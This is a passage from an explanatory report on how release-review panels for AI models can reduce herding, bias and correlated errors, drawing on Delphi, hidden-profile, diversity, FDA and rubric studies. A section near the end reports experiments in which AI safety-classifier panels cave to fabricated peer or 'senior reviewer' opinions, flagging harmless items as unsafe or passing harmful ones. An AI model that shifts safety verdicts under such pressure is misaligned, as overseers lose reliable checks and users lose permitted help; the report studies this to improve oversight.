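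All these methods depend on an honest facilitator. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that facilitators shape how each opinion is reported back to the panel, and that consensus methods tend to lose the conditions experts attach to their answers. It proposes using generative AI, supervised by an expert, to help analyse the experts' reasons. On an internal release panel, the facilitator would probably be an employee of the developer. A simpler safeguard is to circulate the reviewers' own words instead of a summary.

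### What early commitment can cost

People who have written down an answer tend to keep it. In the reef study, participants typically changed three of their 13 best estimates, and Hemming and colleagues concluded that they were strongly anchored to their first answers. Some of this may have been justified confidence. But a release reviewer who has signed a memo calling the safeguards adequate has more to lose by changing their mind than an anonymous forecaster does, and may spend the meeting defending the memo. A panel can reduce this risk by sending first judgements only to the facilitator and by asking for a probability and a list of doubts instead of a verdict.

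Panels must also decide how much of the first judgements their members should see. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, model a group whose members share what they know when they think the collective opinion is wrong and want to correct it. Such members need some idea of what the others think. Yet in the hidden-profile experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, people who learned the others' preferences found the right answer much less often. Together with Rowe and Wright's result on reasons, this suggests collecting everyone's judgement privately, circulating the findings and doubts, discussing them, and only then revealing the scores. Nobody seems to have tested that full sequence on a panel of experts.

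Averaging can also hide the view of the one member who is right. Suppose four reviewers expect testers to get past the safeguards in 2%, 3%, 3% and 4% of attempts, and the fifth, who has found a way to combine two known tricks, expects 30%. A chief executive who saw only the median (3%) or the mean (8.4%) would not learn that someone had found a serious hole. IDEA partly addresses this by recording the spread of opinions for the decision-maker.

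Another remedy is to give more weight to experts who have been accurate in the past. Hanea and colleagues cite a review of 73 professional exercises. In 54 of them, this worked better than equal weighting. To measure accuracy, a release panel would need questions whose answers soon become known, such as how long an outside team will take to break a safeguard, because its actual verdicts rarely prove right or wrong so clearly.

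### Members who really disagree

Discussion gives a lone member who is right a chance to persuade the others, which averaging their judgements does not. The best evidence comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), in which students chose a pilot for an airline. One of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, and the other three had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six facts about each candidate, chosen so that the best one looked slightly worse than the rest. The students wrote down whom they preferred, and the researchers used these preferences to form groups of three.

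| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had seen all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and they mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. In one group that fully agreed, members compared preferences, found that they matched, and ended the discussion without exchanging any facts.

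In some groups, two members favoured the same wrong candidate and one favoured the right one. A majority vote on first preferences would have been wrong in every such group, but 65% of them chose correctly after discussion. A panel that only collects and counts independent judgements would lose this benefit of discussion.

As described earlier, Stasser and Titus found no advantage for groups that disagreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think that experiment hardly tested whether disagreement helps, because at most 15 of its 57 groups had the intended mix of preferences. Their own experiment also has weaknesses. They could not assign preferences at random, so students who spotted the best candidate from partial facts may have been better judges to begin with. All the students also knew that a correct answer existed. The gap between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant, while the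 gap between 26% and 62% is much firmer.

It is also unclear how much disagreement a panel needs. In this experiment, a single dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. In a 2002 study by several of the same researchers, 5% of groups with one dissenter solved the problem, compared with 50% of groups in which all three members disagreed. However, one member of each group with a three-way split must have been right from the start.

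Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, found that groups did better than their members' first judgements would predict, but worse than people who faced none of the usual obstacles of group discussion. The groups seemed to fall short mainly because they brought out too little information. In the experiment in *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who listed and organised all the information about the options were more likely to identify the best and the worst. A release panel could keep such a list on a shared screen, with one column for findings that favour release and another for findings against it.

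Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 used panels of AI models instead of people. They are of some practical interest because assessors now hand part of their analysis to AI agents. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three models rated scientific papers, discussed them and rated them again in private. The second ratings were closer to human experts' verdicts.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the other experiment, which led some AI judges to a well-founded belief and others to a mistaken one. After a debate, the judges with the well-founded belief in one kind of three-judge panel were right 97% of the time. After the panel deliberated, they were right only 85% of the time, while the misled judges improved from 4% to 15%. Judges in the minority were far more likely to switch than judges in the majority,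 so deliberation pulled everyone towards the majority, whichever side was right. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. People may do better, as the title indicates, but a panel that consults several AI reviewers should keep their separate first answers.

### Members who play a part

When a panel's members all agree, the usual remedy is for the chair to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared people who faced a real dissenter with people who faced a devil's advocate whose true opinion was unknown, the same as the assigned position, or the opposite of it. The real dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate did.

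An experiment that Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) rules out the obvious explanation that sincere people argue better. Participants discussed how much compensation someone should receive, believing that the other arguments came from fellow participants, though the researchers had written them in advance. On the first ballot, two of the others agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In the dissent conditions, a third used identical arguments for a high sum, either as their own opinion or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. According to the 2001 paper, an earlier study comparing sincere dissent with devil's advocacy found that the advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

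Part of the difference may be reasonable. An objection is evidence partly because somebody competent was worried enough to raise it. If a panel thinks a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a colleague sincerely objects to 60% of unsafe models and 15% of safe ones, that colleague's objection should raise the panel's estimate to 50%. A devil's advocate objects to every model, so the objection alone should leave the estimate at 20%, and only new evidence in it should change anyone's mind. Another reason, which Nemeth gives in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

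Nemeth's experiments measured what individuals thought and proposed after reading arguments, not whether groups reached correct decisions. Devil's advocates look better when group decisions are measured. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave teams a hidden profile, and teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed it freely. The teams with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which the researchers thought might make the decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams used to criticising ideas without falling out, and expect it to help less when the right answer is harder to find.

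The results are compatible, since Waddell and colleagues compared having an advocate with having no organised dissent, while Nemeth and colleagues compared an advocate with a real dissenter. A panel should therefore look for genuine doubts before it appoints an advocate. Independent first judgements make this easy, because the facilitator can see who was least convinced and ask that person to open the discussion of the risks. If everyone is confident, an advocate is probably still better than nothing, provided that the job rotates so that colleagues don't learn to ignore one reviewer.

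### A second panel, a silent chair and written dissent

Companies could go further and set up a second panel to argue against release. The nearest evidence concerns dialectical inquiry, in which one side builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the two sides debate. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared it with devil's advocacy in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. Both methods used assigned roles, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a full opposing panel is worth setting up. Decision-makers might be less likely to dismiss a second panel's objections as role-play if the company filled it with people who already doubted the model's safety.

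There is little direct evidence that a chair should speak last. A 1998 study that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite found that when the leader's information pointed to the wrong choice, groups decided better under a leader who invited participation than under a directive one. Speaking last is only one part of a participative style. Still, the rule is easy to adopt, and it matters most where the chair has power over the members' careers or, as in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, makes the final decision when the group needs one.

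Support for anonymous written objections comes from research on the Delphi method. In Graefe and Armstrong's study, Delphi students typed their comments behind partitions and felt freer to take part than students in open meetings. Anonymity is harder to keep on a panel of five, where everyone will recognise the statistician's complaint about sample sizes and may just as easily trace an objection from the only outside member. The procedure would work better if the company collected objections from more people, including the engineers who ran the tests, and had the panel answer each one in writing.

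In a minority opinion, a member who disagrees with the panel's decision explains why in writing, and the opinion goes to the chief executive or the board with the majority's recommendation. Experiments on whether this improves decisions seem to be lacking. The argument for it is that the board cannot tell from a four-to-one vote whether the fifth member found a flaw in the safeguards or merely preferred a different test. Critics of the United Nations panel made much the same complaint about its smoothed consensus. Written dissent might also encourage doubters to speak, though it could make them more stubborn once they have signed something. Once a company had a few years of records, it could test the practice fairly by comparing minority opinions with later incidents.

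These procedures do little to reduce correlated errors, and a scoring rubric may have the same blind spots as the people who wrote it. The table therefore matches each procedure to one of the other mechanisms and treats the choice of members as the way to address correlated errors.

| Procedure | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private first judgements, then a private final one | Herding and social pressure | Delphi groups usually beat open meetings, often narrowly |
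| Reasons and findings before preferences | Unshared information, social pressure | Good results in experiments, untested on release panels |
| A written list of all findings | Unshared information | An experiment on individual judgements |
| Members who already disagree | Early agreement, unshared information | A strong student experiment, with mixed earlier results |
| Devil's advocate | Early agreement | Better than free discussion, weaker than real dissent, more personal conflict |
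| Second panel against release | Early agreement | Very little |
| Chair speaks last | Deference to authority | Indirect |
| Anonymous written objections | Social pressure | Indirect, and hard to keep anonymous on a small panel |
| Written minority opinions | Dissent that never reaches the decision-maker | Almost none |

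## Does a more varied membership make better decisions?

A company has to change who sits on a panel to reduce the mistakes all its members share. Psychologists make two opposite predictions about what will happen when it does.

A varied panel should cover more of a problem than a uniform one, because people with different training and experience know different things and tend to make different mistakes. But according to social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and colleagues set out in the 1970s, people take some of their self-respect from the groups they belong to and favour other members of those groups. A panel of three engineers and two lawyers may therefore split by profession, and its members may share less information and trust each other less than five engineers would.

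Both predictions can be true of the same panel. A virologist may know the fact that settles the case, but the engineers may give it little weight because it comes from a virologist. Results from real organisations are mixed too. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) cites a field experiment in which student teams started real companies, and teams whose members differed more in cognitive ability did better. It also cites two studies of US federal agencies, one linking an ethnically varied workforce to better performance and the other to worse.

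### Evidence from teams at work

Wallrich and colleagues searched for such studies in 13 languages and combined 615 reports, which contain 2,638 estimates of how a team's variety on some trait correlates with its performance. Their work is a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the results existed, so they had less room to choose the analysis with the most striking answer.

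They sorted the traits into three kinds. Demographic variety mostly meant gender and age. Cognitive variety mostly meant level and subject of education, but also included personality and values. Job-related variety mostly meant length of service and function, such as marketing or engineering.

| Kind of variety | Correlation with performance | Chance that the more varied of two teams does better |
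|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 51.3% |
| All kinds together | 0.024 | 50.8% |
| All kinds, research and development teams only | 0.058 | 51.8% |

The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the more varied of two randomly picked teams performs better, assuming that variety and performance both follow a bell curve. With no correlation, that chance would be 50%. The average correlations are all positive and unlikely to be due to chance alone, but with this many studies even a trivial correlation would be statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to call any correlation below 0.1 insubstantial. A correlation of 0.024 means that variety on a given trait accounts for about 0.06% of the differences in performance between teams.

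Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations between a team's variety and its performance lie between −0.167 and 0.215. At the lower end, the more varied of two teams does better 45% of the time, and at the upper end 57%. Variety therefore seems to help some teams and hurt others, so a company would want to know which kind its release panel resembles.

Variety probably helps release panels more than it helps most teams. The correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams, mainly because job-related variety mattered more in research. It was also higher for creative or innovative results. Cognitive and job-related variety helped more when the task was complex, which the researchers defined as needing postgraduate education or extensive professional expertise, but demographic variety did not. Release review would count as complex under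 this definition, though the definition was broad enough to include professional sport. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, complexity made only a marginal difference, and only for cognitive variety. Even for complex tasks, the average correlation stayed below 0.1.

Teams did slightly better when members differed in degree subject, function or nationality, but variety in age, ethnicity, level of education or values made no clear difference. Wallrich and colleagues think the first group of traits reflects differences in knowledge, while the second mostly reflects membership of social groups. Teams with more variety in gender and length of service also performed better, which doesn't fit this explanation very well. These results weakly support choosing release panel members by what they know.

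The studies could understate what a well-chosen outsider adds, because most of them measured variety crudely. The most common measure, the Blau index, is the chance that two randomly drawn members fall into different categories, when the same member can be drawn twice. A panel of five engineers scores 0. Replacing one engineer with a virologist raises the score to 0.32, and replacing another with a second virologist raises it to 0.48. The index treats all categories as equally different, so a machine learning engineer, a software engineer and a statistician score the same as a machine learning engineer, a virologist and a police investigator. It also doesn't measure whether the panel needs a virologist.

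Nearly half of the estimates come from management teams, whose results depend on much more than their decisions. When performance was measured by the company's finances, the average correlation was only 0.011. A panel that judges one file at a time might gain more from variety than a management team does, but the meta-analysis can't show whether that is true.

The average for demographic variety may also be too high, because statistically significant negative results appeared in print only about a third as often as the researchers expected. A correlation does not show that variety causes good performance, since successful companies can afford to recruit more widely.

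Some researchers expect variety to help up to a point and then do harm as friction grows. Of the 534 reports in English, 33 tested for such a curve, and most of those that made a prediction found some support for it, but only one properly tested whether performance ever starts to fall. A related theory concerns faultlines, which are divisions between subgroups that differ in several ways at once. Suppose a panel has three engineers who all work for the developer and two lawyers who both come from outside. Profession and employer divide this panel into the same two subgroups. If one of the lawyers worked for the developer and one of the engineers came from outside, the panel would be just as varied on both traits, but they would no longer divide it in the same way.

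How authority is shared may matter as well. Variety was more often associated with better performance in countries whose cultures are less accepting of unequal power. Wallrich and colleagues take this as a sign that different perspectives are heard only when authority is shared. This evidence is indirect, because few studies recorded who held authority inside the team. If Wallrich and colleagues are right, a varied group whose chair makes the final decision would gain less from its variety than one whose members decide together.

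Performance ratings are a poor guide to whether a mixed panel works. When Wallrich and colleagues kept only objective measures of team performance, its correlation with job-related variety fell from 0.042 to 0.025, and its correlation with demographic variety rose from 0.014 to 0.025. The gaps are tiny, but they suggest that people rate teams with mixed jobs slightly too high and teams with mixed ages, genders or ethnicities slightly too low. If a chief executive asks colleagues whether a new panel is working well, their answers may mostly reflect what they already believed about diversity.

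Earlier reviews also found small average effects that depended on the setting. In *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, Joshi and Roh combined 39 studies of 8,757 teams and found very small direct effects, which doubled or tripled once they accounted for industry, occupation and type of team. This supports paying attention to the setting, although even the tripled effects were fairly small.

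### Why variety gives so little by itself

The categorization-elaboration model is the leading attempt to join the two predictions. In this model, variety can lead members to exchange and combine what they know (information elaboration), but it can also lead them to sort one another into "us" and "them" (social categorization). The result depends on which process is stronger, which can explain why studies disagree. However, according to *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, later research has paid little attention to how the two processes interact.

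Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, in *It's about the process, not the product*, studied team processes rather than results. They combined 406 estimates from 38,304 teams and found that demographically varied teams did more social categorisation, which is the drawback the model predicts. They found no support for the predicted benefit, that such teams also exchange and combine more information.

The drawbacks of variety can't be very large, because demographic variety did not lower performance on average in Wallrich and colleagues' data. They also summarise an earlier meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues (2021), which found that teams whose members differed in personality, values or culture had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) but performed about as well as other teams.

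Traylor and colleagues studied demographic variety, so their result does not settle whether a mix of professions leads people to share more. But it makes it risky to assume that discussion will improve just because a group's members differ. The hidden-profile experiments show how much worse a group's decisions can be when members don't share what they know.

### Membership of the FDA's committees

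FDA drug and device committees provide some evidence on mixed professions. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* used transcripts from before and after the FDA changed its voting rule to measure how widely each meeting's discussion ranged. To isolate the effect of the rule, Markou and Chan controlled for changes in committee membership, so their model also includes an estimate for each feature of the membership.

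Discussions were more varied on committees whose members came from more professions, had attended more meetings together, or had larger financial conflicts of interest. Consumer representatives, who speak for the public, were also associated with more varied discussion, but this link was weaker and could more easily be due to chance. The shares of women, temporary members and patient representatives had no clear link to how varied discussions were.

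These associations are modest. By the published estimates, doubling the number of professions on a committee was associated with an increase in variety about a seventh as large as the one that followed the new voting rule. Adding one consumer representative to a committee of twelve was associated with an increase less than a tenth as large.

Markou and Chan suggest that people who know one another worry less about looking foolish and so share more of what they know. This agrees with the murder-mystery experiment by Gruenfeld and colleagues. It also complicates the advice to recruit outsiders, since an outsider is usually a stranger at first. A company could get some of the benefits of both variety and familiarity by choosing people from different fields and keeping them together for several reviews, although they might then begin to think alike.

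Expertise may explain why conflicts of interest were associated with varied discussion. The FDA needs a reason to let someone with a declared conflict take part, and the usual reason is that the person knows a lot about the subject.

The researchers included all of these features only as control variables, to get a fair estimate of something else. The FDA chooses members to suit the product, so a drug that might damage both the heart and the liver will bring in extra specialists, but its meeting would cover many topics whoever attended. None of the four features clearly predicted whether a vote was unanimous, and the study did not test whether committees with a wider mix of professions gave safer advice.

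Reserving a seat for the public also doesn't guarantee an independent member. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has policies to limit conflicts among its scientific members but has paid less attention to representatives from advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. An AI company that reserves a seat for civil society could have the same problem. Many nonprofits in AI safety depend on a few donors, so adding another organisation may bring less independence than it appears to.

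### Knowledge against independence

The people who know most about a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds one, or with people who do. Scientific funding has the same problem. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) measured both the expertise and the bias of grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists judge proposals from other scientists.

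According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Li measured a project's quality by the number of citations it later earned, which the committee could not have known. Committees with close reviewers were better at telling which projects would do well. But close reviewers were also more inclined to favour work in their own area, regardless of its quality.

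On balance, knowledge slightly outweighed bias. Li estimated that barring close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. Citations may overstate the value of close reviewers' judgment, because people who work on the same subject tend to cite one another. A funder that valued the appearance of fairness could reasonably accept such a small loss. A release panel might lose more by barring close reviewers if only a handful of people understand a given safeguard, or less if an outsider can learn enough in a few weeks.

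Bias can also do harm that a comparison of funded projects would not show. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li describes a researcher who expects the NIH to be prejudiced against her field and so puts less effort into her work and her application. The American Economic Association adds that a field that looks like a club may put newcomers off entirely. If outside assessors expect a company's own reviewers to dismiss their findings, they may likewise spend less time looking for problems, leaving no record of what they would have found.

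*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers judged proposals more harshly when the work was intellectually closer to their own. This may be because specialists see flaws that others miss, and because the reviewers did not know whose work they were judging. The paper's own data also showed signs that the seniority of reviewers and applicants affected scores, which could reflect personal networks. Bias may therefore come less from sharing a specialty than from knowing the applicant.

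Money is a more obvious source of bias, but studies of the FDA's committees have not clearly shown which way it sways votes. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, examined how members with financial ties to drug companies voted. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one, and the second result was stronger. A member's level of expertise predicted votes better than either measure of conflict.

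One possible reason for the reversal is that a broad definition includes ties to a drug's competitors, which would give a member a reason to vote against it. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference abstract, described a plan to separate ties to the drug's maker from ties to its rivals, and to separate bias from skill. The first distinction would matter a good deal for AI reviews, because someone who owns shares in a rival developer has an incentive to find fault with a new model, and most conflict rules would treat that person the same as a shareholder in the model's own developer.

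Cooper and Golec also looked at a law that effectively kept members with conflicts off the committees. The average member's expertise dropped sharply, and the committees voted for approval more often. The law may not fully explain the increase in approval votes, because the FDA was also changing its voting rule in those years, but it probably didn't lead to the stricter scrutiny its supporters wanted.

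Independent members also improve a vote less than one might expect. In the earlier example, five similar reviewers share one judgement half the time. Suppose two of them are replaced with outsiders who are equally accurate and always judge independently.

| Panel of five | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five similar reviewers | 76.8% |
| Three similar reviewers, two outsiders right 70% of the time | 76.8% |
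| Three similar reviewers, two outsiders right 60% of the time | 74.1% |
| Two similar reviewers, three outsiders right 70% of the time | 81.0% |

Replacing two members of a five-person panel with outsiders changes nothing. When the other three share a judgement, they outvote the outsiders, and when they don't, the panel was already independent. If the outsiders know less about AI than the people they replace, the panel gets worse. It improves only when outsiders are in the majority, which few companies are likely to allow.

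A minority of outsiders can still help by changing other members' minds before the vote, as lone members who were right often did in the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. A company might also do better to let insiders with strong ties give evidence and answer questions but not vote, so that the panel keeps their knowledge. This seems sensible, but neither the NIH study nor the FDA studies tested it.

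### Can AI systems supply the variety?

A company that can't find enough qualified outsiders could add AI models to the panel, as reviewers or as advisers to the human members. Models from several developers are cheap to consult, and they don't own shares or need to get on with colleagues. Adding them makes a panel more accurate only if the models make different mistakes from one another.

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this with six open models from six families. Each model labeled items such as user questions and chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, first alone and then again after reading a message with the opinions of six fictional reviewers. In one condition all six reviewers gave the wrong label, and in a control condition all six abstained. The researchers then took a majority vote of the models, with four of six needed to flag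 an item.

The table shows how often the models flagged harmless items. The last column gives the rate the panel would have had if the models' mistakes had been independent.

| What the models saw | Average model | Majority of six | Majority, if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six peers who gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

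When the models worked alone, voting helped only about half as much as it would have if their mistakes had been independent. Models from different families apparently find the same items difficult. Using five families therefore provided some variety, but much less than it would have if each family had made independent mistakes.

Voting made the results worse after the message with the wrong label. One harmless question asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when judging alone and unsafe after the message. Every possible panel of three flagged at least 99.6% of harmless items, so two models rarely called the same harmless item safe. Some of the rise was unrelated to the wrong label, because the models also flagged more items when asked again alongside silent peers.

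When the message disagreed with a model's verdict, the model switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time. The panel's share of missed harmful items therefore rose only slightly, from 6.3% to 7.7%. This bias toward caution is still a problem, because a panel that objects to everything gives a company no way to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

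An authority could also push the models towards leniency. When a single "senior reviewer" called a harmful item safe, one model gave up its correct verdict 99% of the time, another 76%, two about a third of the time, and the other two never did. A release file often begins with the developer's own summary, which may have a similar effect.

Telling a model to think independently is not a reliable fix. In the one model with enough changed verdicts to measure, that instruction restored the original verdict in 44% of those cases. Hu and Qu think it is safer to give each model the item separately, so that no shared message can reach them all, but they did not test a complete system that does this.

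The experiment concerned content moderation, and its main panel used small models far behind those of late 2026. The researchers also tested four OpenAI models separately, and the results varied widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in every time, GPT-4.1 mini on 8–20% of items, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini on 12–58%, depending on the set of items. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current frontier model would behave. A company can run the same check itself by giving each model the file alone, then with whatever summary or discussion the panel would share, and comparing the verdicts.

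AI models can also influence the human members. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 crowdworkers in Japan to make 50 predictions each with the help of one, three or five AI advisers. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person would want to see a speed date again. They gave an answer, read the advice, and answered again. Each adviser was a simple decision tree, right 70% of the time, with an explanation written by a language model. The trees differed because each was trained on a different random sample of the data.

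Three advisers were better than one for two of the three tasks. In the income task, participants with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. Five advisers gave no reliable improvement over one. Giving some advisers human names and faces made no difference to accuracy or to how much people relied on them.

Whether the advisers agreed mattered more. The next table shows how often participants with five advisers switched answers when their first answer differed from the majority's.

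| Advisers' answers | Income | Reoffending | Speed dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting adviser made people noticeably less likely to give way to the panel in the reoffending and dating tasks. The drop in the income task was smaller and could be due to chance. With three advisers, participants who were right at first kept their answer in the income task only 21% of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, compared with 60% when the advisers disagreed. One ally had a similar effect in Asch's line experiments, although the dissenter here was a decision tree.

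Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because advisers who agree are more likely to be right. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, the trees determined which cases got unanimous advice, so those cases were probably easier, which may explain part of the difference. When the advisers split three to two, participants' accuracy did not improve and they became less confident, so more disagreement is not always better.

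The participants were also not experts and had no files of their own to consult. A release reviewer who has spent a week on the evidence would probably be harder to sway than a crowdworker who has spent a minute on a stranger's income. But the trees disagreed often because the researchers built them from different samples of data, whereas commercial models learn from much of the same text. A panel that consults three commercial models may therefore see a unanimous answer more often than it should, with no dissenting answer to weaken its influence.

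## How does training reviewers compare with changing the process?

A company that keeps the same reviewers can train them to notice and resist their own biases, or it can change the steps they follow, for example by setting the criteria before anyone opens the file. Organisations often choose training because it is easy to arrange and signals good intent, according to CREST, a British research centre on security threats. Experiments mostly favour changing the process, although the difference is less certain than it first appears.

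### The direct comparison

Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025), in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, searched eight databases for tests of both approaches and found 38 studies in 26 articles. They defined implicit bias as the unintended influence of characteristics such as race, gender or age on how people judge others. Each study had to measure a decision about another person, such as a hire, a grade or a treatment, and not just attitudes. The participants were professionals or people playing the part of professionals.

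The researchers called an effect strong if the measure clearly reduced bias across the whole sample and on all outcomes.

| What the study tried to change | Studies | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| What people see when they decide | 10 | 7 |
| How much structure the decision has (protocols, rubrics, criteria set in advance) | 8 | 7 |
| **Process, total** | **18** | **14** |
| Whether people check their own judgement | 9 | 3 |
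| What people assume about others | 5 | 3 |
| Automatic associations | 4 | 1 |
| **Decision-maker, total** | **18** | **7** |
| Both process and decision-maker | 2 | 0 |

If the two approaches were equally good, a gap as large as 14 successes against 7 would appear by chance about 4% of the time. But that calculation treats the studies as independent, and all seven successes in the first row come from a single article about the layout of candidate lists. Without that article, changing the process worked in 7 of 11 studies and trying to change the decision-maker worked in 7 of 18, a gap that would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

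Some of the other successes are also modest. Three hiring experiments asked evaluators to shortlist six candidates instead of three. The longer lists included more women, but the evaluators' final choices didn't change. Only one study in the second row failed, so at least two of these experiments must be among its seven successes.

The count may also understate how well training works. In seven of the 38 studies, participants showed little or none of the expected bias, so no measure could have reduced it. Those seven studies come from six articles, four of which tested ways of changing the decision-maker. The categories also overlap. One of the more successful attempts to change the decision-maker was an on-screen reminder, shown to people rating job applicants, that age can distort judgement. Another was a step that made teachers pause and plan before sending a pupil to be disciplined. A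 company could build either into a form, making it a change to the process.

Most of the evidence comes from simplified tasks. Merla and colleagues rated half the studies low on overall realism and only four high, and only six studies checked whether an effect lasted. Two interventions had strong effects on professionals doing their real jobs. One was a process change, a hospital protocol for managing labour, and the other was a training programme for police officers.

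The review is also limited to bias about the people being judged, so it is most relevant to similarity bias and in-group preference. Merla and colleagues left out anchoring (sticking too close to a first number or impression) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports what one already believes), and they did not look for tests of conformity. Their count therefore can't show whether training would help a reviewer speak up against four colleagues.

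### How rubrics and pre-set criteria work

A rubric lists what an evaluator should look at and describes what each score means. Quinn (2020) tested one on 1,549 American schoolteachers in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, and gives the details in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. The teachers read a short account of a weekend, supposedly by a seven- or eight-year-old boy. The copies differed only in the name of the writer's brother, which was Dashawn in half of them, to suggest a Black author, and Connor in the rest, to suggest a white one.

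The teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level". About 35% of those who read the Connor version put it at grade level or higher, compared with about 30% of those who read the Dashawn version. The teachers then rated the same text on a four-point rubric that asked only how well the writer recounted an event. The gap disappeared on the rubric, where about 37% of teachers gave each version at least the second-highest score, for recounting an event "with some detail".

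The first scale left teachers to decide whether spelling, length or imagination mattered most, and how good was good enough. Their impression of the author could influence each of those decisions. The rubric specified both the priorities and the standard.

The experiment has weaknesses. Every teacher had already graded the same text once before using the rubric, which had fewer points on its scale and a narrower question. Quinn acknowledges that the difference in scale length might explain part of the result. The teachers' measured racial attitudes didn't predict how biased their grades were. That may be because the attitude test was crude or the sample too small, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a course aimed at attitudes would have closed the gap.

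Setting criteria in advance works similarly. In one hiring experiment in the review, male evaluators showed a gender preference, which disappeared when they had to say how much each criterion mattered before reading the applications. CREST explains that people otherwise adjust their standards to fit an early impression and then justify the result.

Suppose a release panel has two tests of the same safeguard. The developer's engineers, who knew little biology, attacked it for a long time without getting past it. An outside assessor's virologists got past it in less time. The panel scores each test out of ten for length and for expertise, and has to decide which one to rely on.

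| Test | Length | Expertise | Total if length counts for 70% | Total if expertise counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineers | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Outside virologists | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

A reviewer who trusts colleagues more than outsiders can favor the engineers' test by arguing that length matters most. If the outsiders had run the longer test, the same reviewer could have argued that expertise matters most. Both arguments sound reasonable, and the reviewer may not notice the switch. If the panel decides beforehand that expertise counts for 60%, the virologists' test scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6, whoever employs them.

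The reviewer could still score too generously. Raising the engineers' expertise from 5 to 7 would give their test a score of 7.8 and reverse the result. The panel therefore also needs a rubric that defines a 5 and a 7, for example by requiring at least one tester who has done the relevant laboratory work for a 7.

The hospital protocol went further than this by specifying when staff should take particular steps during labour. After the hospital introduced it, caesarean rates fell among Black patients and their babies were healthier, with no harm to other patients. The protocol took no extra time during care. OpenAI's preset test scores for dangerous capabilities are only partly equivalent, because its reviewers still judge the remaining risk themselves.

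In the layout experiments, evaluators paid more attention to candidates listed one by one than to candidates shown as a group. They chose more minority candidates when the majority candidates were grouped and the minority candidates were listed individually, and fewer when the arrangement was reversed. A release file could similarly draw attention away from worrying results by putting them all under a single heading while giving each reassuring result its own line. This is a guess, since the experiments concerned people rather than findings, but a neutral layout takes almost no effort.

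Rubrics and protocols have drawbacks too. Reviewers who follow a rubric closely may overlook a danger its designers did not anticipate. CREST warns that uneven use can also create new inconsistencies. Very few studies of process changes checked whether decisions became more accurate as well as less biased.

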